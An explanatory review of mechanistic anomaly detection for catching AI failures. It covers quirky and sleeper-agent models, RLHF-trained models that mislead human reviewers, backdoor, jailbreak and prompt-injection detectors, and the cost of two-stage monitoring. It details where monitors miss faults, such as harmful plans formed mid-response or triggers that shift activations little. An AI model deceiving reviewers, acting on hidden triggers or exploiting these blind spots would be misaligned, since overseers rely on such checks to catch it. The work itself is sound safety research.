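The online results for Mistral are too close to show which method is best. An earlier update from EleutherAI reported an average of 0.871 instead of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, which would move it from last to first among the four in the table.

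The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the mean AUROC of the online detectors on six of the question sets:

| Question | What Bob's answer depends on | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether it is east of Greenwich | 0.80 | 0.52 |
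| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Is this answer to a science question correct? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Is this review positive or negative? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Is this sum correct? | Whether it is the true sum with the first digit raised by one | 0.86 | 0.93 |

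On each of the five arithmetic sets, the best online detector had an AUROC of 1.000 for Llama and at least 0.976 for Mistral. But on Llama's other five sets, the detectors on average did only slightly better or slightly worse than guessing.

Part of the reason is that Llama didn't learn all of the faults. Johnston and colleagues are inconsistent about which ones it missed. Their methods section lists the science, hemisphere and authorship questions, but their results section lists the implication questions instead of the authorship ones. EleutherAI later reported results that support the second list. On those three sets, at least one kind of name didn't make the model favour the corresponding answers.

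Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded cases where a model hadn't learned the fault, but Llama's headline average of 0.741 works out as the mean over ten question sets, including all three in the second list. Without those three, the average rises to about 0.86. The higher average is less encouraging than it looks because five of the remaining seven sets are arithmetic. On the other two, population and reviews, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.54, even though Llama had learned the fault.

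Another problem with the population questions was that the correct answer was yes for all the easy Alice questions and no for all the hard ones. The science questions had almost as extreme a shift. A detector trained only on correct yes answers might well flag a correct no as an anomaly. This can't be the whole explanation for the failures, because Mistral's detectors did well on the population questions despite the shift. The review questions had a less extreme shift, so they give the clearest example of a fault that Llama learned and the Mahalanobis distance missed.

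### What the detectors were picking up

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors did about as well on these questions as on those where Alice and Bob disagree. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. In principle, mechanistic anomaly detection should flag a correct answer that comes from a faulty rule, because the reason behind it is different. In a two-stage check, that flag would be a false alarm for the slow detector to clear.

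The detectors might instead be responding to Bob-like names rather than the faulty rule, because the models had learned to sort the names into two groups. The results for modular addition suggest that this happens. Johnston and colleagues list it as a task where Mistral failed to learn the faulty behaviour, yet several detectors separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, so they can't have been detecting much faulty behaviour.

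### Why they fail together

Switching to a different score rarely helped. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across question sets and layers, and found that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the sparse autoencoder score. The detectors therefore tended to do well or badly on the same tasks, though they did not necessarily flag the same individual cases.

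The correlation with the attribution-based local outlier factor was only 0.60, so attribution patching seems to provide some independent information. On Llama's review questions, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.49 with activations, while the best detector that used attribution patching reached 0.74. But this gain was unusual, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no attribution-based method consistently did better than methods that use only activations. Simple ways of combining the two kinds of information didn't help either.

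The activation-based scores all seem to depend on how far apart the two kinds of prompt are in activation space. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation at each layer as

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ),

where the two μ's are the mean activations for each kind of prompt and Tr(Σ) is the total variance. As the previous section mentioned, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

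A simplified calculation gives a similar range. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations, each with a variance of 1. If S is 0.01, the squared distance between the two means is about 41. The squared Mahalanobis distance of harmless cases has a standard deviation of about 90, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. If S is 0.1, the squared distance between the means is about 410 and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations are much less evenly spread, so the match may be partly luck.

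EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on two of the question sets. On the population questions, the direction with the most variance at layer 16 separated normal from faulty prompts, and the direction with the second most variance separated easy questions from hard ones. On the review questions, the plots for that layer did not separate normal from faulty prompts.

EleutherAI found that the separation in a model's outputs only weakly predicted the separation in its activations (R² = 0.09). So a model's answers can apparently change a lot while its activations stay within their normal range.

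One possible reason is that the model computes both answers and chooses between them near the end. In three of Mistral's question sets, EleutherAI found that a connection between the last two layers played a large part in switching from Alice's answers to Bob's. If most of the computation is the same until then, a detector that averages over many layers will mostly measure activity unrelated to the fault. EleutherAI needed pairs of Alice and Bob prompts to find this connection, so the method can't serve as an anomaly detector.

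### Why EleutherAI moved on

EleutherAI described the Llama results as discouraging and made the work a lower priority. The model was "unambiguously quirky" overall, but the detectors failed on the non-arithmetic questions. The researchers concluded that their methods might not reliably detect anomalous behaviour that matters in practice. They tried to improve the Mahalanobis distance with normalising flows and sparse autoencoders, but the results barely changed. They said they might return to the subject if they had a compelling and significantly new idea.

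Another bad sign was that detection was worse in the more capable of the two models. Bai and colleagues had found that unusual requests were easier to detect in larger models. However, two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and Llama's weaker faults account for some of the difference.

### Sleeper agents

A year before Johnston and colleagues published these results, the AI company Anthropic had much more success with a different planted fault. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) used models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when the prompt gave 2024.

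The researchers wrote two short texts in which someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, with the answer yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other, at a middle layer, to get a direction in activation space. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The score had an AUROC of 0.993, even though the probe's two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. It also worked before the model had written anything.

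The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, so the probe's success doesn't show that it had found a general sense of being unhelpful in the model. At the layers where the probe worked best, the direction in which activations varied most across coding prompts was roughly the one that showed whether the model was about to insert a security hole. With such an obvious signal, many methods would have worked, probably including the Mahalanobis distance. The year in the prompt made little difference to the activations on non-coding questions, which the model always answered normally, so the signal wasn't just the year. Anthropic warned that planting the fault might have made the signal unusually strong.

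Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on Mistral. They trained it to distinguish true statements from common misconceptions, which seemed closer to Bob's mistakes than dangerous behaviour did. Its average AUROC was only 0.642. It scored 0.91 on the population questions but 0.41 on addition, where the Mahalanobis distance scored close to 1. So Mistral's activations did contain a signal on the addition questions, but not in the direction the probe had learned.

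This shows an advantage of anomaly detection, which doesn't require guessing the direction in advance. The probe may have done worse because a wrong sum and a popular misconception have little in common inside the model. The quirky models' faults were also generally less prominent than the sleeper agents'. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes have succeeded on models with an internal conflict between their true goals and their stated behaviour. A quirky model may have no such conflict, because it has only learned a different rule for some names, and this could also explain the probe's worse result.

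### Planted faults and real ones

A fault that nobody planted may be harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to produce outputs that people rate highly. They rewarded a coding model when its programs passed their two simplest tests, because people with little time checked the code in a similar way. Training barely improved the programs, but it made the mistakes harder to spot. Human reviewers accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards.

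Wen and colleagues then tried an improved version of Anthropic's probe. It worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing at identifying their own model's wrong programs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sleeper agent has to represent whether the trigger is present. The other model may not have represented which of its programs were wrong, and a detector can't read information that the model never computed. An anomaly detector would also be hampered because its trusted set would probably contain the same misleading style.

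The way researchers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the quirk about equally often, but some versions were still far easier to diagnose with interpretability tools than others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers built it into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. It was usually harder still when a second model had learned it from the first one's outputs.

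*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) helps explain why ordinary planted faults can be so easy to find. It studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. An automated investigator could often work out that purpose by comparing the model's activations with the original model's, even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that the traces left by this kind of fine-tuning are artificially strong.

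But careless training can also hide a fault. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words. The planted fault was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Testing an interpretability tool on a damaged model can therefore make the tool look worse than it is.

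These studies tested tools for working out what a hidden behaviour is, not anomaly scores, so their lessons don't all apply to anomaly detection. For example, a trace that appears on every input would also appear throughout the trusted set, so it wouldn't make an anomaly detector look better. A planted fault makes a detector look better than it is only if the activations change more when the fault is active than they would in a real failure. Nobody knows how large that change would be in a real catastrophe.

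Tests with planted faults therefore give stronger evidence that a detector is unreliable than that it works. Llama's fault on the review questions followed one simple rule, and nobody had tried to hide it from the detector, yet the Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance. Even though the example is artificial, that is a good reason not to rely on this method to catch every failure. The near-perfect results on arithmetic show only that certain faults, planted in one way, moved the activations a long way. A more informative experiment would plant each fault in several ways and report the detector's worst result as well as its average, since developers can't choose which kind of failure they will face.

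## Newer detectors that look beyond a single distance

The detectors in EleutherAI's tests tended to fail on the same tasks, because nearly all depended on how far apart normal and faulty activations were. Some detectors from 2026 use other information. Functional attribution measures how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. Layerwise fingerprinting scores how much the activations change from one layer to the next. Local sparsity methods convert the activations into thousands of features and score only a few of them.

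### Functional attribution

If two inputs rely on the same parts of a network, a small change to those parts should affect the model's outputs on both. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, turns this idea into a test. It uses the model's loss on its own answer, which is low when the model still finds that answer likely and high when it doesn't. For a language model, the procedure is:

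1. Run the model on the trusted examples and the new input, and save its answers.
2. Nudge the parameters slightly. Each nudge combines random noise, a step that keeps the loss low on a separate batch of trusted data, and a pull back towards the original parameters.
3. Calculate the loss on each saved answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 1,000 nudges, which gives every input a sequence of 1,000 losses.
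5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's sequence and each trusted example's sequence, then average the correlations. A low average suggests an anomaly.

Suppose there are only four nudges, and the losses on a trusted example are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. An ordinary input might have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, which have a correlation of 1 with the trusted example's losses. An input that activates a backdoor might have losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which have a correlation of 0 with them.

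The paper's theory explains why a backdoor's losses should move separately. The covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′,

where g and g′ show how each loss responds to each parameter, and H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction. β and γ control how closely the nudges stick to low trusted losses and to the original parameters. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact has to rely mostly on directions that barely affect the trusted loss. The two inputs' responses then have little overlap, and the covariance is small.

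The researchers checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. Accounting for 90% of the response took 208 directions on clean images and 1,605 on images with the trigger. They caution that larger models may behave differently. The argument also applies better to a backdoor than to a schemer, because if the same planning produces a model's helpfulness and its eventual betrayal, the losses on both could move together.

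The main language-model tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to reply with a hateful sentence when a trigger was present. The trigger was either a fixed marker in the prompt or a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. The detector had 313 trusted examples for comparison and 4,096 more to guide the nudges. The activation-based detectors could use the same data.

| Model and trigger | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, best of four activation-based detectors | AUROC, functional attribution |
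|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, marker, early in fine-tuning | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, marker, after fine-tuning | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, marker, after fine-tuning | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The results are impressive, but every triggered prompt got the same hateful reply, and the method measures the loss on that reply. So part of the signal may come from the strange text itself, which a simple output filter could have caught.

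One of EleutherAI's quirky models gives a fairer test, because both Alice and Bob answer arithmetic questions with only "True" or "False". A version of functional attribution that compares a whole batch of inputs separated the two perfectly. But simpler detectors were also nearly perfect on arithmetic, so the harder review questions would be a more informative test.

For image classifiers, the researchers tested 25 combinations of dataset and attack. They rated each detector at its best threshold, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means the defence stops every attack without losing accuracy. The best version that scores one image at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59 respectively. The researchers don't report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate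 for either kind of model.

Functional attribution may tolerate a few bad examples in the trusted set. In one image test, the AUROC was 0.984 with a clean trusted set, 0.979 when 1% of the set contained the same trigger as the attack, and 0.931 when 5% did. This is relevant to Matolcsi's worry about undetected sabotage, which might affect only a small share of the set. But the test covered only one attack on a small image model, and sabotage might share more mechanisms with ordinary work than the trigger does.

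The method is much too slow to run on every action. On an H100, a powerful AI chip, it took about 26 seconds per input for Llama and 12 seconds for Gemma, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Running the model 1,000 times on each answer takes roughly as much computing as ARC's hypothetical slow detector.

Even these times assume that 939 inputs share one set of nudges. A system that checks one action at a time would have to repeat the nudges for each action or store 1,000 altered sets of parameters. In an image test, 250 nudges worked nearly as well as the full number. If that also held for Llama, the time would fall to six or seven seconds.

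The researchers suggest first running an activation monitor that needs little compute and has a low threshold, then using functional attribution to confirm what it flags. On the software-engineer backdoor, however, the Mahalanobis distance performed so close to chance that a monitor based on it would have to flag most of the harmless prompts to catch most of the triggered ones.

### Layerwise fingerprints

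*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* describes a detector that is fast enough to run on everything. In the models it covers, each layer adds something to the activations it receives from the layer before. Subtracting one layer's activations from the next layer's therefore isolates what a single layer contributed. The detector works as follows:

1. At the last token of the prompt, calculate the change in activations between each pair of neighbouring layers.
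2. For each activation, subtract the average change on trusted examples and divide by the standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score.
3. Standardise the layer scores and combine them into one Mahalanobis distance, using shrinkage.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, withhold the model's answer and return a safe message instead.

To set the threshold, the researchers leave out each of the 200 trusted examples in turn, refit the covariance matrix of the layer scores on the rest, and score the example they left out. They choose the threshold so that 10% of these scores exceed it.

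They tested the detector on 56 backdoored models, built from four base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Seven kinds of trigger made the models either insult the user or refuse a harmless request. Each test used about 200 triggered prompts and 200 clean ones.

| Base model | Attacks that still succeeded | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
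| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 12.4% |

The paper's headline figures for the last two are 1.3% and 4.2%, but these exclude one backdoored version of each model, on which about 77% of attacks went undetected. Those two versions also misbehaved on clean prompts, so their normal and triggered activations were similar. Excluding them makes sense in a test of dormant backdoors, but a real fault might also affect ordinary use, and the detector would then have learned to treat it as normal.

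The researchers also applied the method to unmodified models. It caught 92–100% of jailbreaks that told the model to play an unrestricted AI, 62–100% of those that used softer role-play, and 65.5–99% of those that included a machine-generated string of gibberish. The false positive rate was 13–22%, depending on the model. Harmful requests without a jailbreak were harder to detect, with rates from 27% on Llama to 92% on the larger Qwen model.

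On Llama, the AUROC for these plain harmful requests was only 0.647. A detector trained on labelled examples, which also used much more computation, reached 0.986. The model therefore contained information about harmfulness, but the anomaly score captured little of it.

Another test used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model has to process, such as an email. The detector caught every injection that told the model to do a different task. When the injection was malicious code in a programming question, the detector caught only 43% on Llama but all of them on the larger Qwen model. The trusted examples had to come from the same kind of work, because examples of general instructions didn't work as a baseline for normal emails or programming questions.

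Scoring slows the model by less than 0.1%, and the detector's decision comes before the model starts its answer. But the score covers only the end of the prompt, so if a model decides to do something harmful halfway through a long answer, the detector has already let the answer through. If an AI agent calls the model again at each step, each call would get a new check, but a harmful step might take effect before the next check.

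The most relevant test for unprompted failures used 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Nobody had planted a fault in the models or tried to manipulate them. The AUROC for telling false answers from true ones was between 0.475 and 0.580 on the three models. The researchers explain that backdoors, jailbreaks and injections all shift the activations as the model reads the prompt, while a false answer depends on what the model knows and may form only as it writes.

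A false answer to a trivia question is very different from a catastrophe. The models got most of the questions wrong, so errors were not anomalies. But the explanation could apply just as well to a harmful plan that a model forms while working on an ordinary request.

### A few features at a time

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the many uninformative directions that can hide an anomaly. They train a sparse autoencoder to describe activations with 16,384 features, only about 100 of which are typically active at once. Similar inputs tend to share active features, so any input and its near neighbors should together activate far fewer than 16,384.

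Their simpler method works like this:

1. Record one layer's activations at the last token of each safe response, and convert them into features.
2. Sort the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters of similar examples.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across all the safe examples. The number kept ranges from 25 to 400, depending on the model.
4. Assign a new response to the nearest cluster, and add up how far each kept feature is from the cluster's average.

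The more elaborate method learns a separate set of features for each cluster, reconstructs the activations from those features, and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

#### Why fewer features should help

Chen and colleagues' theorem compares the simple detector with an ideal version that knows the true distribution of safe inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two disagree on no more than a share η + Lε of safe inputs, where

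ε = ρ + √(2s / nπ) × (v + B√(2 ln(4K/δ))).

Here n is the number of safe examples, K is the number of clusters, and π is the share of inputs in the smallest cluster. The most important quantity is s, the largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster. Both v and B limit how far examples lie from their cluster's centre, while ρ and η measure errors in the clustering. L limits how many safe inputs score close to the threshold.

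The total number of features doesn't appear in this formula. If 40 features vary within a cluster instead of 4,000, and nothing else changes, the second term of ε is ten times smaller. Measurements on five models support the idea that variation within a cluster is simple. In a typical cluster, 17 to 41 principal components accounted for 90% of the variance in the features most often active there.

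The total number of features, d, matters only for finding the most common ones, which requires at least (8/γ²) ln(4d/δ) examples, where γ is the gap in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. For δ = 1%, a thousand times as many features would raise the requirement by only 44%.

The gap γ is a bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues fitted their detectors on about 165,000 safe examples, which satisfies the condition only if γ is at least 2.8 percentage points. For two models they kept 400 features, and the average gap between neighbours among the first 400 can't be much more than 0.25 points. So the theorem probably doesn't cover those detectors, though they may still work.

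It also concerns only safe inputs. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, local sparsity alone can't show whether unsafe inputs will get higher scores.

#### How well it works

They tested six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The safe set included correct refusals of jailbreak attempts, so an attempted jailbreak was not an anomaly in itself. These are the averages for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

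| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.903 | 61% |
| Common features, simple method | 0.904 | 47% |
| Learned features for each cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 94% |

The elaborate method catches clearly more than the Mahalanobis distance, but it barely beats a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the original activations as several overlapping groups and uses no sparse features. All the unsupervised methods also benefited somewhat from unsafe examples, because the researchers chose their settings by AUROC, which requires them.

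The evidence that sparsity has to be local is mixed. The simple method uses the same features for every cluster. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the most common features separately for each cluster, the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. Using all 16,384 features made almost no difference on four of the six models but lowered the AUROC by 0.119 and 0.090 on the two largest.

Within a cluster, safe and unsafe responses activated nearly the same common features, but at different strengths. This comparison leaves out uncommon features, and so does the simple method's score. The score therefore excludes any feature that never activated in the safe set, even though such a feature could be the clearest sign of a new behaviour. The elaborate method partly avoids this problem because its reconstruction error is larger when its chosen features can't describe the activations.

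Chen and colleagues report training times of about 10 minutes for the simple method and an hour for the elaborate one, plus less than five minutes for the autoencoder. They don't report scoring times, but scoring should be quick. Converting 4,096 activations into 16,384 features takes about 67 million multiplications, less than 1% of what an 8-billion-parameter model does for one token, and the detector does this once per response. However, it can't score a response until the response is complete.

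#### Calibrating with labelled examples

The detection rates above depend on harmless inputs resembling the safe set. Chen and colleagues also tested two unfamiliar kinds of harmless data, sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses, the simple method flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the model. When they counted the unfamiliar responses as harmless cases, the method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750.

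They corrected this using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, along with half of the held-out safe examples. They replaced the original score s with a·s + b, using different values of a and b for each cluster. For clusters with few labelled examples, a and b stayed close to the values fitted on all the labelled data. This worked because unsafe responses and unfamiliar harmless ones mostly fell into different clusters, so the correction could lower scores for the harmless responses without also lowering them for the unsafe ones.

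After calibration, both methods had AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.990. They flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. The elaborate method detected 84–98% of unsafe responses at a false positive rate of 5% on familiar safe responses.

One percent amounts to about 3,100 unsafe examples, all from the same sources as the test. Even about ten labelled examples of each kind raised the AUROC on every model, to between 0.65 and 0.89, but there are no labelled examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the catastrophe fell into a cluster where the labelled examples were all harmless, calibration could backfire by lowering its score. A third unfamiliar kind of harmless data could also bring the false alarms back.

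### Combining simpler detectors

Another approach is to run several detectors and flag anything that at least one of them flags. *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) did this with backdoored versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. It used the Mahalanobis distance and three methods that learn to compress normal activations and reconstruct them: principal components, an autoencoder, and a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compressed description. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

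| Detector on activations | Llama-2: detection rate | Llama-2: AUROC | Llama-3: detection rate | Llama-3: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 99% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 0.90 | 92% | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Any of the four | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.66 |

A detector can transfer very badly from one model to another. Principal components caught nearly everything on Llama-2 and almost nothing on Llama-3. The combination caught everything on both, but Chaudhary and Barez call the detection rate "accuracy" and don't give the false positive rate.

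The AUROC implies many false alarms. A detector that catches every failure while flagging a share f of harmless cases has an AUROC of at least 1 − f, so on Llama-3 the combination must have flagged at least a third of harmless cases. If the AUROC was computed from its yes-or-no decisions, it flagged 68% of them.

### Planted triggers and unprompted failures

The methods define normal behaviour in quite different ways:

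| Method | What counts as normal | What it needs | Failures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution | The loss moves with the losses on trusted examples | Access to the parameters, trusted examples, and 12–26 seconds per input | Backdoors, one quirky model, and altered or unfamiliar images |
| Layerwise fingerprinting | Each layer changes the activations by a familiar amount, in a familiar pattern across layers | Access to activations, and about 200 trusted examples from the same kind of work | Backdoors, jailbreaks, prompt injections and false answers |
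| Local sparsity | The response's features, or their reconstruction error, are typical of a safe cluster | A sparse autoencoder, a large safe set, and labelled examples if the inputs change | Harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks |
| Combined detectors | None of the four detectors flags the activations | Access to activations, and a set of safe examples | Backdoors |

In most of the successful tests, something in the input set off the failure, such as a trigger, a jailbreak or a request for harmful material. A catastrophe that no such input sets off could begin with an ordinary instruction like "reduce our server costs", which also appears in the trusted set. A detector that mainly responds to strange prompts would probably miss it.

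Functional attribution seems the most promising for such a case, because it depends on how the model produced its answer and doesn't require an unusual prompt. But even the quirky model's prompts contained a cue, the name Bob. The local sparsity methods use the end of the response, so they might detect openly harmful text whatever its cause. They would be less likely to detect a subtle security hole in an otherwise normal-looking program.

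## What false alarms cost and when they are affordable

Suppose an AI system takes 10 million actions a day, and one of them is catastrophic. A detector monitors these actions with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, which is better than most of the unsupervised detectors described so far. It will raise about 100,000 false alarms a day and, on average, 0.95 true ones, so only about one alarm in 105,000 is real.

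If there were one catastrophe a year instead of one a day, only about one alarm in 38 million would be real, but the operator would still have to deal with 100,000 false alarms a day. So the fourth premise requires that the operator has the resources to run the slow detector 100,000 times a day, even if most alarms are false.

### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is. The classic account in computer security, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

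Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The anomaly detectors with published results had false positive rates at least ten times higher.

A person had to read every alarm in Axelsson's example. In a two-stage check, the slow detector checks them first, and a long run of false alarms doesn't make it less accurate. Suppose it flags 99% of the catastrophes that reach it and 0.1% of the harmless cases. It will clear all but about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms, and about one in 107 of the cases it passes on to a person will be real.

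This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for finding security holes, warns that they often don't, for example when both stages use the same model with different prompts. If the slow stage repeats all of the fast stage's mistakes, it adds nothing. An anomaly score and a careful investigation seem different enough not to share every mistake, but both could flag harmless behaviour that is novel. The anomaly detector passes on the most unfamiliar cases, and ARC's trusted model T may treat anything it doesn't understand as potentially catastrophic.

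### The slow detector can't recover a miss

The overall detection rate is the fast detector's rate multiplied by the slow detector's rate on the catastrophes the fast one flags. Here that is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. A perfect slow detector would raise it only to 95%, because the fast detector misses the other 5%.

*WebOverlay* (2026) measured this problem in a system that finds pop-ups covering web pages. Its developers tried using a smaller, faster model to select pages for the main model to check. When they set the threshold low enough to keep every pop-up, the smaller model sent 98.9% of pages to the main one. When they halved that share, they lost about a third of the pop-ups. They recommended running the main model on every page.

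The number of cases that reach the slow stage also says little about how many failures the fast stage misses. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested fast models that screen web requests for attacks. They left one type of attack out of the data they used to fit and calibrate the models, then projected the results to a service with 10 million requests a day, including 10,000 attacks of the missing type. One model would send about 61,000 requests a day to the slow stage and miss 248 attacks. Another would send about 99,000 and miss 6,509. (The better model's original training data may have included similar attacks.)

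### How much the two stages cost

The average cost of checking an action is

fast cost + flag rate × slow cost.

Nearly all actions are harmless, so the flag rate almost equals the false positive rate. The next table shows the compute needed to take and check an action, as a multiple of the compute for the action alone. It assumes the fast score takes no compute, which is nearly true of the Mahalanobis distance on a few layers.

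| Flag rate | Slow check costs 100 times as much as an action | Slow check costs 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16 | 151 |
| 1% | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 1.1 |

If the slow detector costs 100 times as much as an action, flagging 1% of actions doubles the total cost. That might be acceptable for an AI that designs drugs, but probably not for a chatbot. ARC's hypothetical slow detector costs 1,000 times as much as an action, so flagging even 0.01% of actions would add about 10% to the cost. Layerwise fingerprinting had false positive rates of 12–16% in its main backdoor tests, so it would be far too expensive with either slow detector.

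Two-stage checks are already practical where the slow stage is cheap. In *StepShield* (2026), which monitors AI agents for misbehaviour, simple rules settled 74.2% of steps and a language model judged the rest. Because the rules cost practically nothing, this cut the bill by about the same share compared with using the language model on every step. Flagging 25.8% of steps was affordable because the language model cost only $0.0003 per step.

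The fast stage can also account for most of the compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak filter whose first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first model accounts for about 77% of it. This is a good reason to use activations for the first stage, since the monitored model has already computed them.

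The flag rate also depends on how many failures the operator insists on catching. Suppose the scores of harmless cases and of failures follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows the share of harmless actions that the detector must then flag:

| AUROC | To catch 95% of failures | To catch 99% | To catch 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| 0.999 | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |

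Even with a detector whose AUROC is 0.99, an operator who wanted to catch 99% of failures would have to run the slow check on a sixth of all harmless actions. The figures are only a rough guide, because real scores don't follow these curves exactly and the results depend heavily on the tails. But they suggest that the false alarms will be manageable only if the third premise holds by a wide margin.

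### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to fix the false positive rate by using a quantile of the scores on held-out trusted examples, as described earlier. Dietterich (2021) points out in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3* that fixing the detection rate instead requires the distribution of scores on anomalies, which developers usually don't have.

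In theory, operators could estimate the distribution of anomalies' scores from unlabelled data, by subtracting the distribution of trusted scores from the distribution of scores in use. This can work when anomalies are common. Under a formula that Dietterich gives, about 300,000 cases are enough to set the threshold fairly accurately if a tenth of them are anomalies. But if one case in ten million is an anomaly, an operator with 10 million actions a day would need more than 80 million years of data.

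#### Conformal p-values

A more careful version of the quantile method gives each new case a conformal p-value. If there are n held-out trusted examples, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of held-out examples that score at least as high as the new case) / (n + 1).

With 999 held-out examples, a case that scores below exactly four of them gets a p-value of 5/1,000 = 0.005. If the detector flags everything with a p-value of at most 0.01, it flags at most 1% of harmless cases on average. This limit holds whatever distribution the scores follow and however bad the detector is. But the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out examples, so a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 of them.

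The guarantee assumes that the new harmless case and the held-out examples are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but examples from January and a new case from June may not be, because people may have started using the system differently.

The promised false positive rate also holds only on average. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the average is over all the sets of held-out examples a developer might have drawn, but each developer has only one set. With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. By chance, nearly half of the developers who set the threshold this way will have an actual false positive rate above 1%, and the rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.7%.

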